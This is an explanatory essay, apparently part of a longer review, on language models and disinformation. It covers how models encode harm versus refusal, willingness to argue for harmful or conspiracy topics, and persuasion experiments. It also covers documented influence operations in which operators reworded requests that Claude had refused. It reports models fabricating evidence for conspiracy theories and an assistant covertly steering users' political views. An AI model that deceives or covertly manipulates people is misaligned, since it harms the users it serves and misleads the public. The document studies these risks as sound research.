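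### Recognising harm and refusing

A model may treat a claim as false without recognising the request for it as harmful, since plenty of harmless writing is false. Harm recognition, the ability to tell that a request or text is harmful, is therefore a second step. Researchers had already found a direction in models' internal numerical values that controls refusal, and often assumed that it also represented harmfulness.

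In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues gave evidence that a model can register an instruction as harmful and still accept it. They looked at a model's internal values at two points: the last token of the user's instruction, and the last token of the whole prompt, which includes formatting that chat software adds after the user's words. At the first point, harmful instructions clustered together whether or not the model refused them. At the second, instructions clustered by whether the model refused them, so a harmful instruction that it accepted was close to the harmless ones.

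To test whether the two signals had different effects, the researchers added each one while the model processed a harmless instruction. Either signal could make the model refuse. They then followed the instruction with a question asking whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness signal changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal signal generally left it at "No".

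A reader of the LessWrong post about *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal signal mostly makes the model produce words associated with refusing. This weakens half of the test, because the signal could make "No" more likely whether or not the model's assessment of harm had changed. But a bias toward refusal words doesn't explain why the harmfulness signal produced "Certainly", so the evidence that the two signals differ is still good.

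The difference matters in practice because safeguards can fail at the third step even when the second has succeeded. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, studied three models that refused 87.9 per cent of harmful requests under one set of conditions and only 43.9 per cent under another. A measure of harmfulness learned from the first set still separated harmful requests from harmless ones well in the second, although the harmful ones scored lower. Zhao and colleagues used the internal harmfulness signal as a safety filter. With the model Qwen2, the filter identified 75 per cent of one group of harmful prompts designed to get past refusals, while a separate model built as a safety filter identified 17.8 per cent.

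Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, studied what determines whether a model refuses a request. In OLMo-3, an open model whose developers also publish its earlier training stages, representations of moral content formed before post-training, while the mechanism for refusing formed mostly during it. Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the model's internal state between 42 pairs of matched requests. Swapping more of the moral content increasingly changed the model's moral judgements, but the effect on refusal stopped growing at the level that a single direction for harm could produce. About three-quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral representations.

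This experiment partly answers Levinstein and Herrmann's worry about the uncle, because it tests what the model uses as well as what a probe can extract. OLMo-3 used a wide range of moral information to judge whether something was wrong, but its refusals depended on only a narrow part of that information. The result may not hold for other models. In a less thorough test, Llama's refusals seemed to depend on moral content more broadly, and the result for Qwen was unclear.

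### How willing are models to argue for something harmful?

Most research on persuasion measures whether a model succeeds in changing people's minds. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the research organisation FAR.AI, measured whether models would try, which is a matter of propensity rather than ability. This also avoids the ethical problem of testing on real people whether a chatbot can talk them into kidnapping.

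The Attempt to Persuade Eval has 600 topics in six categories, from harmless opinions ("Cake is better than pie") to conspiracy theories ("Ebola outbreaks are orchestrated by corporations") and plainly harmful acts. Researchers instruct the model being tested to persuade a second model, which plays a user who starts out disagreeing. A third model labels whether each message is an attempt to persuade. Its labels matched the majority view of three researchers on 84 per cent of a sample of messages.

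GPT-4o tried to persuade the user on 59 of the 100 plainly harmful topics. When asked to help carry out the same acts, it refused every time. It could evidently treat these acts as grounds for refusal, but it still argued for most of them. Its refusals may have depended more on what the user asked it to do than on what would happen if someone believed the argument.

*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal and colleagues, February 2026) reports results for newer models. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted persuasion on fewer than 10 per cent of the plainly harmful topics, while Gemini 3 Pro did so on almost all of them, up from 35 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate of attempts therefore did not consistently rise or fall as models became more capable. Gemini 3 Pro's rate also depended on its reasoning setting, at about 90 per cent when it was set to reason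 briefly and about 25 per cent when set to reason at length. The other two models stayed near zero at either setting.

The results on conspiracy theories matter more for disinformation. Even GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15 to 20 per cent of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control of AI. The evaluation doesn't measure how convincing the arguments were, and developers have released newer models since. The models' greater willingness on these topics may be partly deliberate, because arguments for conspiracy theories have legitimate uses that arguments for kidnapping mostly lack.

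### Why recognition has a ceiling

Consider a paragraph about Tarnbeck, the fictional town with the clean reservoir:

> My neighbour works at the treatment plant. She says they found something in the reservoir in March and the council told everyone to keep quiet. I've stopped giving the children tap water.

Whether these words are disinformation depends on how they are used. A character in a novel might say them as panic spreads through the town. A teacher might hand them out in a media-literacy lesson and ask pupils to find reasons for suspicion, such as the second-hand source and the vague "something". Neither use is disinformation, but it would be disinformation if a person with no such neighbour posted them from a fake account to frighten people in Tarnbeck.

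A model asked for this paragraph has the prompt, perhaps some earlier conversation, and perhaps a search engine. A search could establish that the water is clean, but that wouldn't reveal how the paragraph will be used, because it is also false in the novel and the lesson. The novelist might describe the plot and the teacher might mention the pupils' age, but the person with the fake account could supply either detail, or give no reason at all. Even a novelist's honest request doesn't rule out harm, because somebody else could later copy the paragraph out of the book and post it.

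Bayes' rule makes the limit more precise. If $D$ means that the user intends to deceive people and $x$ is everything the model can see, then

$$P(D \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid D)\,P(D)}{P(x \mid D)\,P(D) + P(x \mid \text{not } D)\,P(\text{not } D)}$$

Suppose one in a hundred people who ask for such paragraphs intends to deceive (the numbers are invented). If deceivers and honest users write the same prompts, the probability that a user intends to deceive given the prompt, $P(D \mid x)$, stays at 1 per cent however well the model understands the text. Now suppose a user asks for fifty versions that sound like different people, and that deceivers make this request thirty times as often as honest users do. The probability that this user intends to deceive is then about 23 per cent. A model that refused every such request would still turn away more than three honest users for each deceiver.

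Some requests make a harmful purpose much easier to recognize. A prompt for the polling-station report might name a real building and an election the next day, and few people have an innocent reason to want that written as a local news story. Models are least able to recognize harm in ordinary-sounding text when the harm depends almost entirely on who posts it and where.

In one case in Anthropic's report, a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic, who was producing content for a local radio station, asked Claude to name real individuals as militants to draw security action against them. Claude refused, and the operator then reframed the request around anonymous sources. Much of the danger in accusing a named person is in the text itself, so a vaguer story gives a model less to object to, even if the person asking for it has the same aim. The refusal still mattered, because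 a story that names nobody is less likely to get a particular person arrested.

The same operator used Claude to score the station's staff on their articles, and the model flagged the political weighting in the criteria. The operator gave the weighting a neutral label and kept the scoring. In another case, someone in Kenya had Claude write batches of 50 political posts meant to look like spontaneous public comment, and used the same template to advertise shops. The instruction to make the posts look spontaneous was a clue that they would mislead readers about their origin, but the advertising prompts included it too.

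Anthropic's investigators could use evidence that a model in a single conversation doesn't have. They found the Central African operation after a tip from a group that investigates Wagner, and the Kenyan one after a tip from OpenAI about activity on its own platform. Once the content goes live, even the investigators can't directly see what happens to it and have to rely on public reporting and data from other companies.

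## Does a text have to be true, or understood by its writer, to persuade?

A reader who comes across the paragraph about Tarnbeck's water can't see whether its writer understood it, and usually has no quick way to check whether it is true. Persuasion experiments give some idea of how much either matters. Researchers ask people for an opinion, have some of them read a text or talk with a model, then ask again. The persuasion effect is

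$$\text{effect} = \bar{y}_{\text{persuaded}} - \bar{y}_{\text{control}}$$

where $\bar{y}$ is a group's average opinion afterwards, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. If the people who talked with a persuasive model end at 58 and the control group at 50, the effect is 8 percentage points. That could mean that everyone moved by 8 points, or that one person in five moved by 40.

The GPT-3 experiments, now mainly of historical interest, tested single messages or articles. Newer ones use models that can hold a conversation.

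### What makes a model more persuasive

The most detailed evidence comes from three experiments that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models, which argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers varied the model, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the person:

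| Change | Gain in persuasion effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size as the older one | 3.5 |
| Choosing replies with a model trained to predict persuasion | 2.3 for open Llama models, 0.6 for commercial models |
| Further training on about 9,000 persuasive conversations | 0.3 (could be chance) |
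| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

Model size affected persuasiveness, but less than post-training did. The newer GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1), although both are probably much larger. Personalisation, which many people had feared most, never added more than a point with any of the three methods the researchers used. Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion did worse than the plain instruction. One was deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the other person's views before arguing.

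Some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41 per cent more persuasive than its messages, and the difference for GPT-4.5 was 52 per cent. Much disinformation is posts and articles, so the results for conversations probably overstate how persuasive a false news story by the same models would be.

### More claims, fewer of them true

To find out why the instruction to use facts worked so well, the researchers counted 466,769 checkable claims in the conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84).

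Models were more persuasive when they made more claims. Across the different instructions, each additional claim in a conversation was associated with a gain in persuasion of about 0.3 points. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when the researchers told it to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise.

Of all the claims, 81 per cent scored above 50 for accuracy, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62 per cent of the time when it was instructed to use facts, and 78 per cent of the time with a different instruction. In the 500 conversations the researchers identified as likely to be most persuasive, the effect was 15.9 points. About 30 per cent of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average.

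Two other results, however, suggest that false claims do not persuade better than true ones. When the researchers told Llama-3.1-405B to make information up, its persuasive effect did not increase, although this test was weak because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. And among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. Inaccuracy therefore looks like a by-product of making many claims, since a model that has to produce 25 factual claims in nine minutes may run short of accurate ones.

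Further training on persuasive conversations made the Llama models' claims 4.9 points more accurate without making the models less persuasive, so the trade-off between accuracy and persuasiveness isn't inevitable.

### A small model with a good editor

One of the Llama models, Llama-3.1-8B, is small enough to run on a laptop. By itself it moved opinion by about 6 points. The researchers then had it write at least 12 possible replies at each turn and used a second model, called a reward model, to choose among them. If $h$ is the conversation so far and $R$ is the reward model's prediction of how far a reply will move the person, the system sent

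$$y^* = \underset{y \in \{y_1, \dots, y_{12}\}}{\arg\max}\; R(h, y)$$

This raised the effect to about 9 points, level with the older GPT-4o, a far larger model.

The small model's weights were the same with and without the reward model, so it understood the issues, the arguments and the person equally well in both cases. Its side of the conversation became about 50% more persuasive because the reward model chose which reply to send. A text's persuasiveness therefore doesn't depend only on what its writer understands. The reward model also selected replies for how much they were predicted to change the person's opinion, not for whether they were true.

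Persuasion may still require comprehension. The reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on 56,283 persuasive conversations, so a large model was selecting the small model's replies. Someone who accepts the systems reply to Searle could say that the comprehension belonged to the two models together. The small model also had to produce at least one good reply in twelve, on subjects from housing to national security, which probably takes some functional comprehension. The researchers did not test how much either model had.

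In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of comprehension, the ability to work out what a listener knows and wants and to plan around it. In their game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. The persuader knows everything about the proposals, but the target knows only part. To win, the persuader has to reveal two particular facts and hold others back, because a target who learns everything will choose a different proposal.

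The first target was a program that responded only to relevant facts. When persuaders could see what the target knew and valued, OpenAI's o3 model won 65 per cent of games and people won 22 per cent. When they had to ask the target for this information, o3 won 6 per cent, no better than chance, and people won 29 per cent.

The researchers then replaced the program with people. Without information about the target, o3 now won 51 per cent of games against people who were playing an assigned role, and 43 per cent against people who used their own values. Human persuaders won 34 and 37 per cent respectively. In these games o3's messages contained very few questions and revealed a lot of facts. It seems to have persuaded people without working out what each of them needed to hear, which fits the small benefit of personalisation in the 2025 experiments.

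These differences between o3 and the human persuaders could be due to chance, since some groups had as few as 23 games. The program may also have been an unusually awkward partner, because it never volunteered anything, whereas people often say what they care about without being asked. The game tested whether o3 could model its listener, not whether it understood the proposals. Still, of these experiments, it comes closest to separating persuasion from one kind of comprehension.

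### Models against advertisements, debaters and canvassers

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared models with real campaign advertisements. In August 2025, some participants watched a 30-to-60-second video supporting a policy that lets illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. Others talked about the policy with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 or Grok 4. The video raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the models raised it by 20.3 on average.

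The models also did better in a second comparison, about the minimum wage (13.6 points against about 6 for the advertisement). But the advertisement failed to display, so the researchers had to estimate its effect from an earlier study. Both comparisons were between a short video and a conversation in which the model typically wrote about 600 words, so they partly compare formats.

The 2025 experiments' instruction to use facts gave no overall advantage here. It made little difference to Claude Sonnet 4 and reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points. Asking for more facts therefore does not reliably make every model more persuasive.

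For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited much stronger human opponents. Their 56 elite debaters included four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Most later returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. People who didn't know whether they were talking with a person or a model then rated their agreement with a policy:

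| Persuader | Persuasion effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The models averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models lost their lead but still matched the coached debaters, who had spent years learning to argue. The models' checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The lead therefore seems to have come from how much the models could write in the time, and is not evidence that they understood the issues better.

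Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did ($R^2$ of 0.89 and 0.75, where 1 is perfect prediction). The people they were persuading also seemed largely unable to detect inaccuracy, since a persuader's share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether they felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

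### Persuading people of things that are false

Most political opinions are neither true nor false, so these experiments show only indirectly how well models can deceive. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, used a quiz with known answers. Each quiz taker answered ten two-option questions, either alone or while chatting with a partner, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right or wrong answer. They paid quiz takers for correct answers and human partners for successful persuasion.

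| Quiz taker's partner | Correct when the partner argued for the right answer | Correct when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paid person | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2 per cent right. Claude raised scores more than the human partners did when arguing for the right answer, and lowered them more when arguing for a wrong one. Quiz takers still chose Claude's answer more often when it was right (89 per cent of the time) than when it was wrong (46 per cent), partly because many of them already knew the answer.

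Claude's lead also shrank during the quiz, starting at about 13 points on the first question and falling by roughly a point per question. Quiz takers became less likely to follow it when it argued for wrong answers, but not clearly less likely when it argued for right ones. People who had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed its advice less often afterwards. Readers can evidently learn to distrust a persuasive source, but they need to catch it in an error first, and few readers of a report about a distant reservoir could do that.

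In a follow-up, another model, DeepSeek v3, had no clear overall advantage over people. It was better at persuading quiz takers to choose wrong answers, although the researchers had to compare it with the human partners from the first study.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested something closer to real disinformation. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. One participant's confidence that the government sprays "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49 to 99 per cent after a conversation in which GPT-4o invented evidence. It fell to 10 per cent after a second conversation corrected the false claims.

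The table shows the average change in belief from before the conversation to after it, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers did not use a control group, but earlier experiments with the same method had found almost no change in people who talked about something else.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
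| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

About nine in ten of the theories were false, but without the instruction to be accurate, GPT-4o was about as good at promoting them as at debunking them. Debunking did produce more very large changes. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people moved by at least 40 points when the model debunked a theory, and 7 per cent did when it promoted one.

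Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut the share of plainly false claims it made for the theories from 23 to 6 per cent and reduced their effect on belief by roughly two-thirds. Part of the reduction came from the roughly 15 per cent of conversations in which GPT-4o failed to argue for the theory, often because it started presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64 per cent of its usual effect. It could still support a false conclusion with mostly true claims, for instance by stressing suspicious-looking facts and leaving out the context that explains them.

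To follow the instruction, GPT-4o had to be able to tell, at least roughly, which claims were accurate, and that is part of functional comprehension. It had the same ability without the instruction, yet made false claims about four times as often. Its comprehension helped it persuade people of either conclusion, but did not keep it to the true one until someone asked for accuracy.

GPT-5.2, by contrast, followed the instruction to promote a conspiracy theory in only 21 per cent of conversations. It usually argued against the theory instead, so belief fell by 14 points on average. Its developer's choices may explain the low compliance rate, since models from three other companies complied at least 88 per cent of the time.

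Other results are more encouraging. When a model corrected the false claims immediately afterwards, people ended up believing the theory less than they had before. Promoting a theory also changed what people said they would post much less than debunking one did. Debunking reduced the proportion who said they would share a post supporting the theory by 24 percentage points, while the increases after Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 promoted it were under 9 points and could be due to chance. People may be more careful about what they say publicly than what they believe privately. However, nobody actually posted anything, and a real campaign would not correct its false claims.

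### Does the effect last, and do people act on it?

In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the study of the debaters, a follow-up after five to ten months found that the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Such fading seriously hinders a campaign to change how a country thinks about immigration, but it matters much less for the false report about the polling station, which only has to be believed until the polls close.

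A change of opinion also doesn't guarantee a change in behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had models ask people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, people who talked with a persuasive model were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than those in a control group.

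But the models and instructions that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Across 15 combinations in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. In the second, the instruction to use facts was the best of eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for collecting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. The finding that persuasion depends on the number of claims may therefore apply only to opinions, and opinion surveys may not measure a model's ability to mobilise people who already agree.

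In the experiment with canvassers, Claude Opus 4.6 and professionals from a British fundraising firm each asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect. Signing a petition and giving away a few pence are also easy, and models may be less successful at persuading people to do harder things.

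### One point or twenty-one?

In all of these experiments, researchers paid people for their attention. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could persuade people during everyday use. They built a general-purpose assistant, had people use it for four weeks, then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant covertly argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant, and at the end people in one of those groups had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

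Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which is indistinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive index of three questions, the covert persuasion had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation had an effect of 0.36, about ten times as large.

These results are compatible because they measure different things. The open conversation shows how far people move when they sit through a sustained argument. The covert result also depends on how often people meet the argument and how much of it they get. Velez and colleagues separate these with a standard calculation:

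$$\text{average effect} = \text{increase in share of people reached} \times \text{effect on each person reached}$$

The covert instruction increased the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on the people it reached. So even if the assistant had reached everyone, the effect would have been only about a fifth of the open conversation's. Of the tenfold difference, roughly a factor of two comes from the assistant not reaching everyone, and roughly a factor of five comes from the covert argument being weaker.

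Both problems appear in the conversations. The assistant mentioned basic income in only 3.4 per cent of them, and four in ten people in the covert group never encountered it, although the researchers had added features to the site to encourage talk about the economy. When the assistant did mention it, the sentences naming it typically totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The 2025 experiments suggest that a brief remark with few facts would persuade poorly. The covert argument's effect may also have faded, because the researchers measured it days or weeks after most people had last encountered the argument, but measured the open conversation's effect immediately.

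The instruction was deliberately restrained. A company willing to argue harder might have had more effect, but its persuasion would also have been easier to notice. Even with the restrained instruction, people in the covert group were somewhat more likely to say that the assistant was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. People who are suspicious can also be harder to persuade. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) found that a short general warning before a conversation gave people some protection against persuasion.

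The field experiment tested a trusted assistant that slipped opinions into conversations about other things. Someone who posts a false report about a polling station can devote the whole report to its claim, but still has to get it to people who might vote there.

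## What have real influence operations used language models for?

An influence operation needs an aim, material for its stories, the wording and a way to reach an audience. In the operations that AI companies and outside researchers have documented, people chose the aim, usually controlled the distribution, and used language models for much of the writing. However, the operation that spread furthest used its model mainly to write reports for the person in charge.

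### Seventy news sites and a radio station

Anthropic traced about 70 news websites to a single Claude account and a French digital advertising agency, LKM Company. Each site looked like an independent local newsroom and published articles under the names of invented journalists. The network produced at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and took different political sides in different countries. Anthropic concluded that paying customers set the aim, though it could not confirm who they were.

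The operators took much of their factual material from news stories published by real journalists. Their software fed these stories to Claude, which rewrote them with a political slant for a particular national audience, sometimes slanting one story in opposite directions for different readers. Claude also wrote some articles from scratch. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes, with the tone adjusted for each region. About 70 matching accounts on X and more than 250 fake commenting accounts promoted the network's articles, but few real people seem to have responded.

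The Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic, whose request to name people as militants Claude refused, already had an audience. Radio Lengo Songo, an FM station, broadcast the material every day. The Wagner group created and funded the station in 2017, according to the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner. The operator supplied the topics and the pro-Russian, anti-French talking points. Claude turned them into scripts, briefings and social media posts, and also drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". The operators also obtained airtime on the national broadcaster in exchange for places on a Russian training programme for journalists.

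Radio Lengo Songo would have had an audience without Claude, and so would Sputnik and RT, the Russian state outlets that published or broadcast text from four other Claude accounts. Across its nine cases, Anthropic found that content reached the most real people when state media distributed it.

### True stories and copied articles

Some operations have used language models to write posts based on real news rather than invented claims. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a campaign that criticised the building of data centres in the United States. The operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They took their facts from legitimate news reports about electricity prices. They used ChatGPT to write short comments and make comic strips that blamed data centres for higher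 household bills, and posted them on X from fake accounts, next to links to the real reports.

The comments could have misled readers even if everything they said about electricity was accurate, because the people behind them were posing as ordinary Americans. OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign spread meaningfully beyond the accounts that ran it. OpenAI has a stake in this debate because it depends on data centres, but its finding that hardly anyone noticed the campaign does little to make its critics look as if they were fooled.

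In August OpenAI exposed a fake think tank, the International Burke Institute, whose articles ChatGPT had not written. The institute claimed to be based in Israel, listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts, and published a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that investigators checked 36 articles linked to the supposed experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. The site attributed one, about migration, to a professor of food science. Other text looked like machine translation. An article on Germany called the "traffic-light coalition" the "Svetofor coalition", using a word for traffic light in Russian and several related languages.

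The operators used ChatGPT mostly for posts promoting the site. They copied the articles themselves from genuine scholarship, which took almost no effort, so a model that could write a plausible academic paper would have added little. They also used the names of real researchers and organizations to gain credibility. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, reports that researchers said the institute had falsely listed them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* reports that UNICEF denied being a partner.

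### Schools, newspapers and a politician

In October, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned the accounts behind two more operations, one Russian and one Iranian. The Russian operators worked mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. They used an invented person, "Mia Clark", to run a research organisation there called the Social Research Center, whose local employees apparently did not know who they were working for. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the centre published seems to have been those employees' own research. Peace Data had hired freelance journalists on similar terms six years earlier.

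The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to an unknown superior. They also used it for some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. At least some of their false claims spread far enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

Their most successful hoax relied on schools and news outlets they did not run. The operators say that in May 2026 they posed as a regional education authority and emailed schools in Lima, Peru, asking them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school held such an event, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). A Polish news story about it then led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest banning professed Bandera supporters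 from entering the country.

The hoax needed little more than a convincing email in official Spanish, which a competent person could have written. It spread because a school followed what looked like an instruction, reporters covered a real event, and a politician already had strong views on Bandera. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that some of the events the operators listed as successes were not their work, so OpenAI warned against accepting their claims of impact. In this case, though, press coverage supports at least part of the story.

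The Iranian operators relied on ChatGPT more heavily. They used it to improve long English articles about the war between the United States and Iran, and to write emails pitching them to editors. They used seven false names to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to write English that legitimate outlets would publish. Here the model's wording probably helped with distribution too, because most of these outlets published an article only if an editor accepted it.

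### How far did they spread?

Investigators at both companies compare operations like these using the Breakout Scale (Nimmo, 2020). Its six categories are based on how many platforms and communities an operation reaches and whether it spreads beyond social media.

| Category | How far the operation has spread | Operations exposed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Chinese comments about American technology policy and tariffs |
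| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | The 70 news sites; the Iranian operators' social media comments |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | The Burke Institute (lower end) |
| 4 | Mainstream media | Central African radio; the Iranian operators' articles |
| 5 | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people | The Russian operation in Latin America |
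| 6 | A policy response or a call for violence | None of these |

OpenAI gave no category for the data-centre campaign. The tariff comments came from a separate group of accounts that OpenAI exposed in the same report.

None of the operations in OpenAI's first report of this kind, published in 2024, scored above Category Two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. The operation in Latin America was the first that OpenAI placed in Category Five. This is weak evidence that better models are helping operations spread further, because that operation got most of its reach from people and institutions that had nothing to do with ChatGPT.

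OpenAI has exposed 30 covert operations, and it observes that those that get content into real media outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. If reach means a category on the scale, this is partly true by definition, because an operation qualifies for Category Four by getting into mainstream media. The Iranian case is more informative because the same operators used the same company's models for both articles and batches of comments. One outlet that ran their articles had nearly two million Facebook followers, while the comments drew few likes, views or replies. The obvious explanation is the difference in distribution, although long articles and short comments differ in other ways too.

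The ratings also involve judgement. OpenAI said the Burke Institute's Category Three rating reflected "some indications of breakout to authentic audiences". Anthropic gave the same rating to an operation in Bangladesh, although it found no evidence that the content had reached anyone beyond the accounts publishing it. In *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it had rated a Russian operation Category Three partly because of partnerships that later turned out to be probably fictional.

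A category describes how far content has travelled, and investigators can assign one without knowing whether the content changed anyone's mind or behaviour. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations that aim to go viral better than it suits others. The false report about a polling station could stay in one neighbourhood's Facebook group, in Category One, and still keep people from voting. In one of Anthropic's cases, an operator copied a real activist's account and used the copy to talk to the activist's contacts inside Iran. An operation like that could endanger several people even if it reached very few.

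### What one site gained from a model

None of these cases shows what the same operation would have achieved without a model. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring this by studying a Russian-linked site that started using a language model some time after it launched.

DCWeekly looked like an American news site until the BBC and Clemson University exposed it in December 2023. By then, researchers had collected nearly everything it had published. Until 20 September 2023, the site copied articles from other outlets, mostly RT and the far-right site The Gateway Pundit, and changed little except the name of the source. It then began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite stories, largely from Fox News and Russian state media.

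The researchers could date the change because the operators carelessly published some of the model's notes along with the articles. One note described an article as favouring Republicans and portraying Democrats negatively, in line with the instructions. Another gave a story about the American tax authority an importance score of 75, which suggests that the operators also used the model to help choose stories.

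The site posted 22,889 articles between April and November 2023, and its daily output after the change was 2.4 times its earlier rate. Wack and colleagues took the earlier rate from a relatively active period, because the site had slowed down in the two months before the change and using those months would have exaggerated the gain.

Copying and pasting already took almost no effort, so easier writing probably doesn't explain the whole increase. An operator who copies articles has to find ones that already have the right slant. With a model, the site's operators could add the slant to a story from a mainstream outlet, or translate a Russian article. The wording was also new, so searching for a sentence from the article no longer led to the original.

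To measure how varied the articles were, the researchers used a statistical model that divides each article's content among 28 topics, and calculated the entropy

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{28} p_i \log p_i$$

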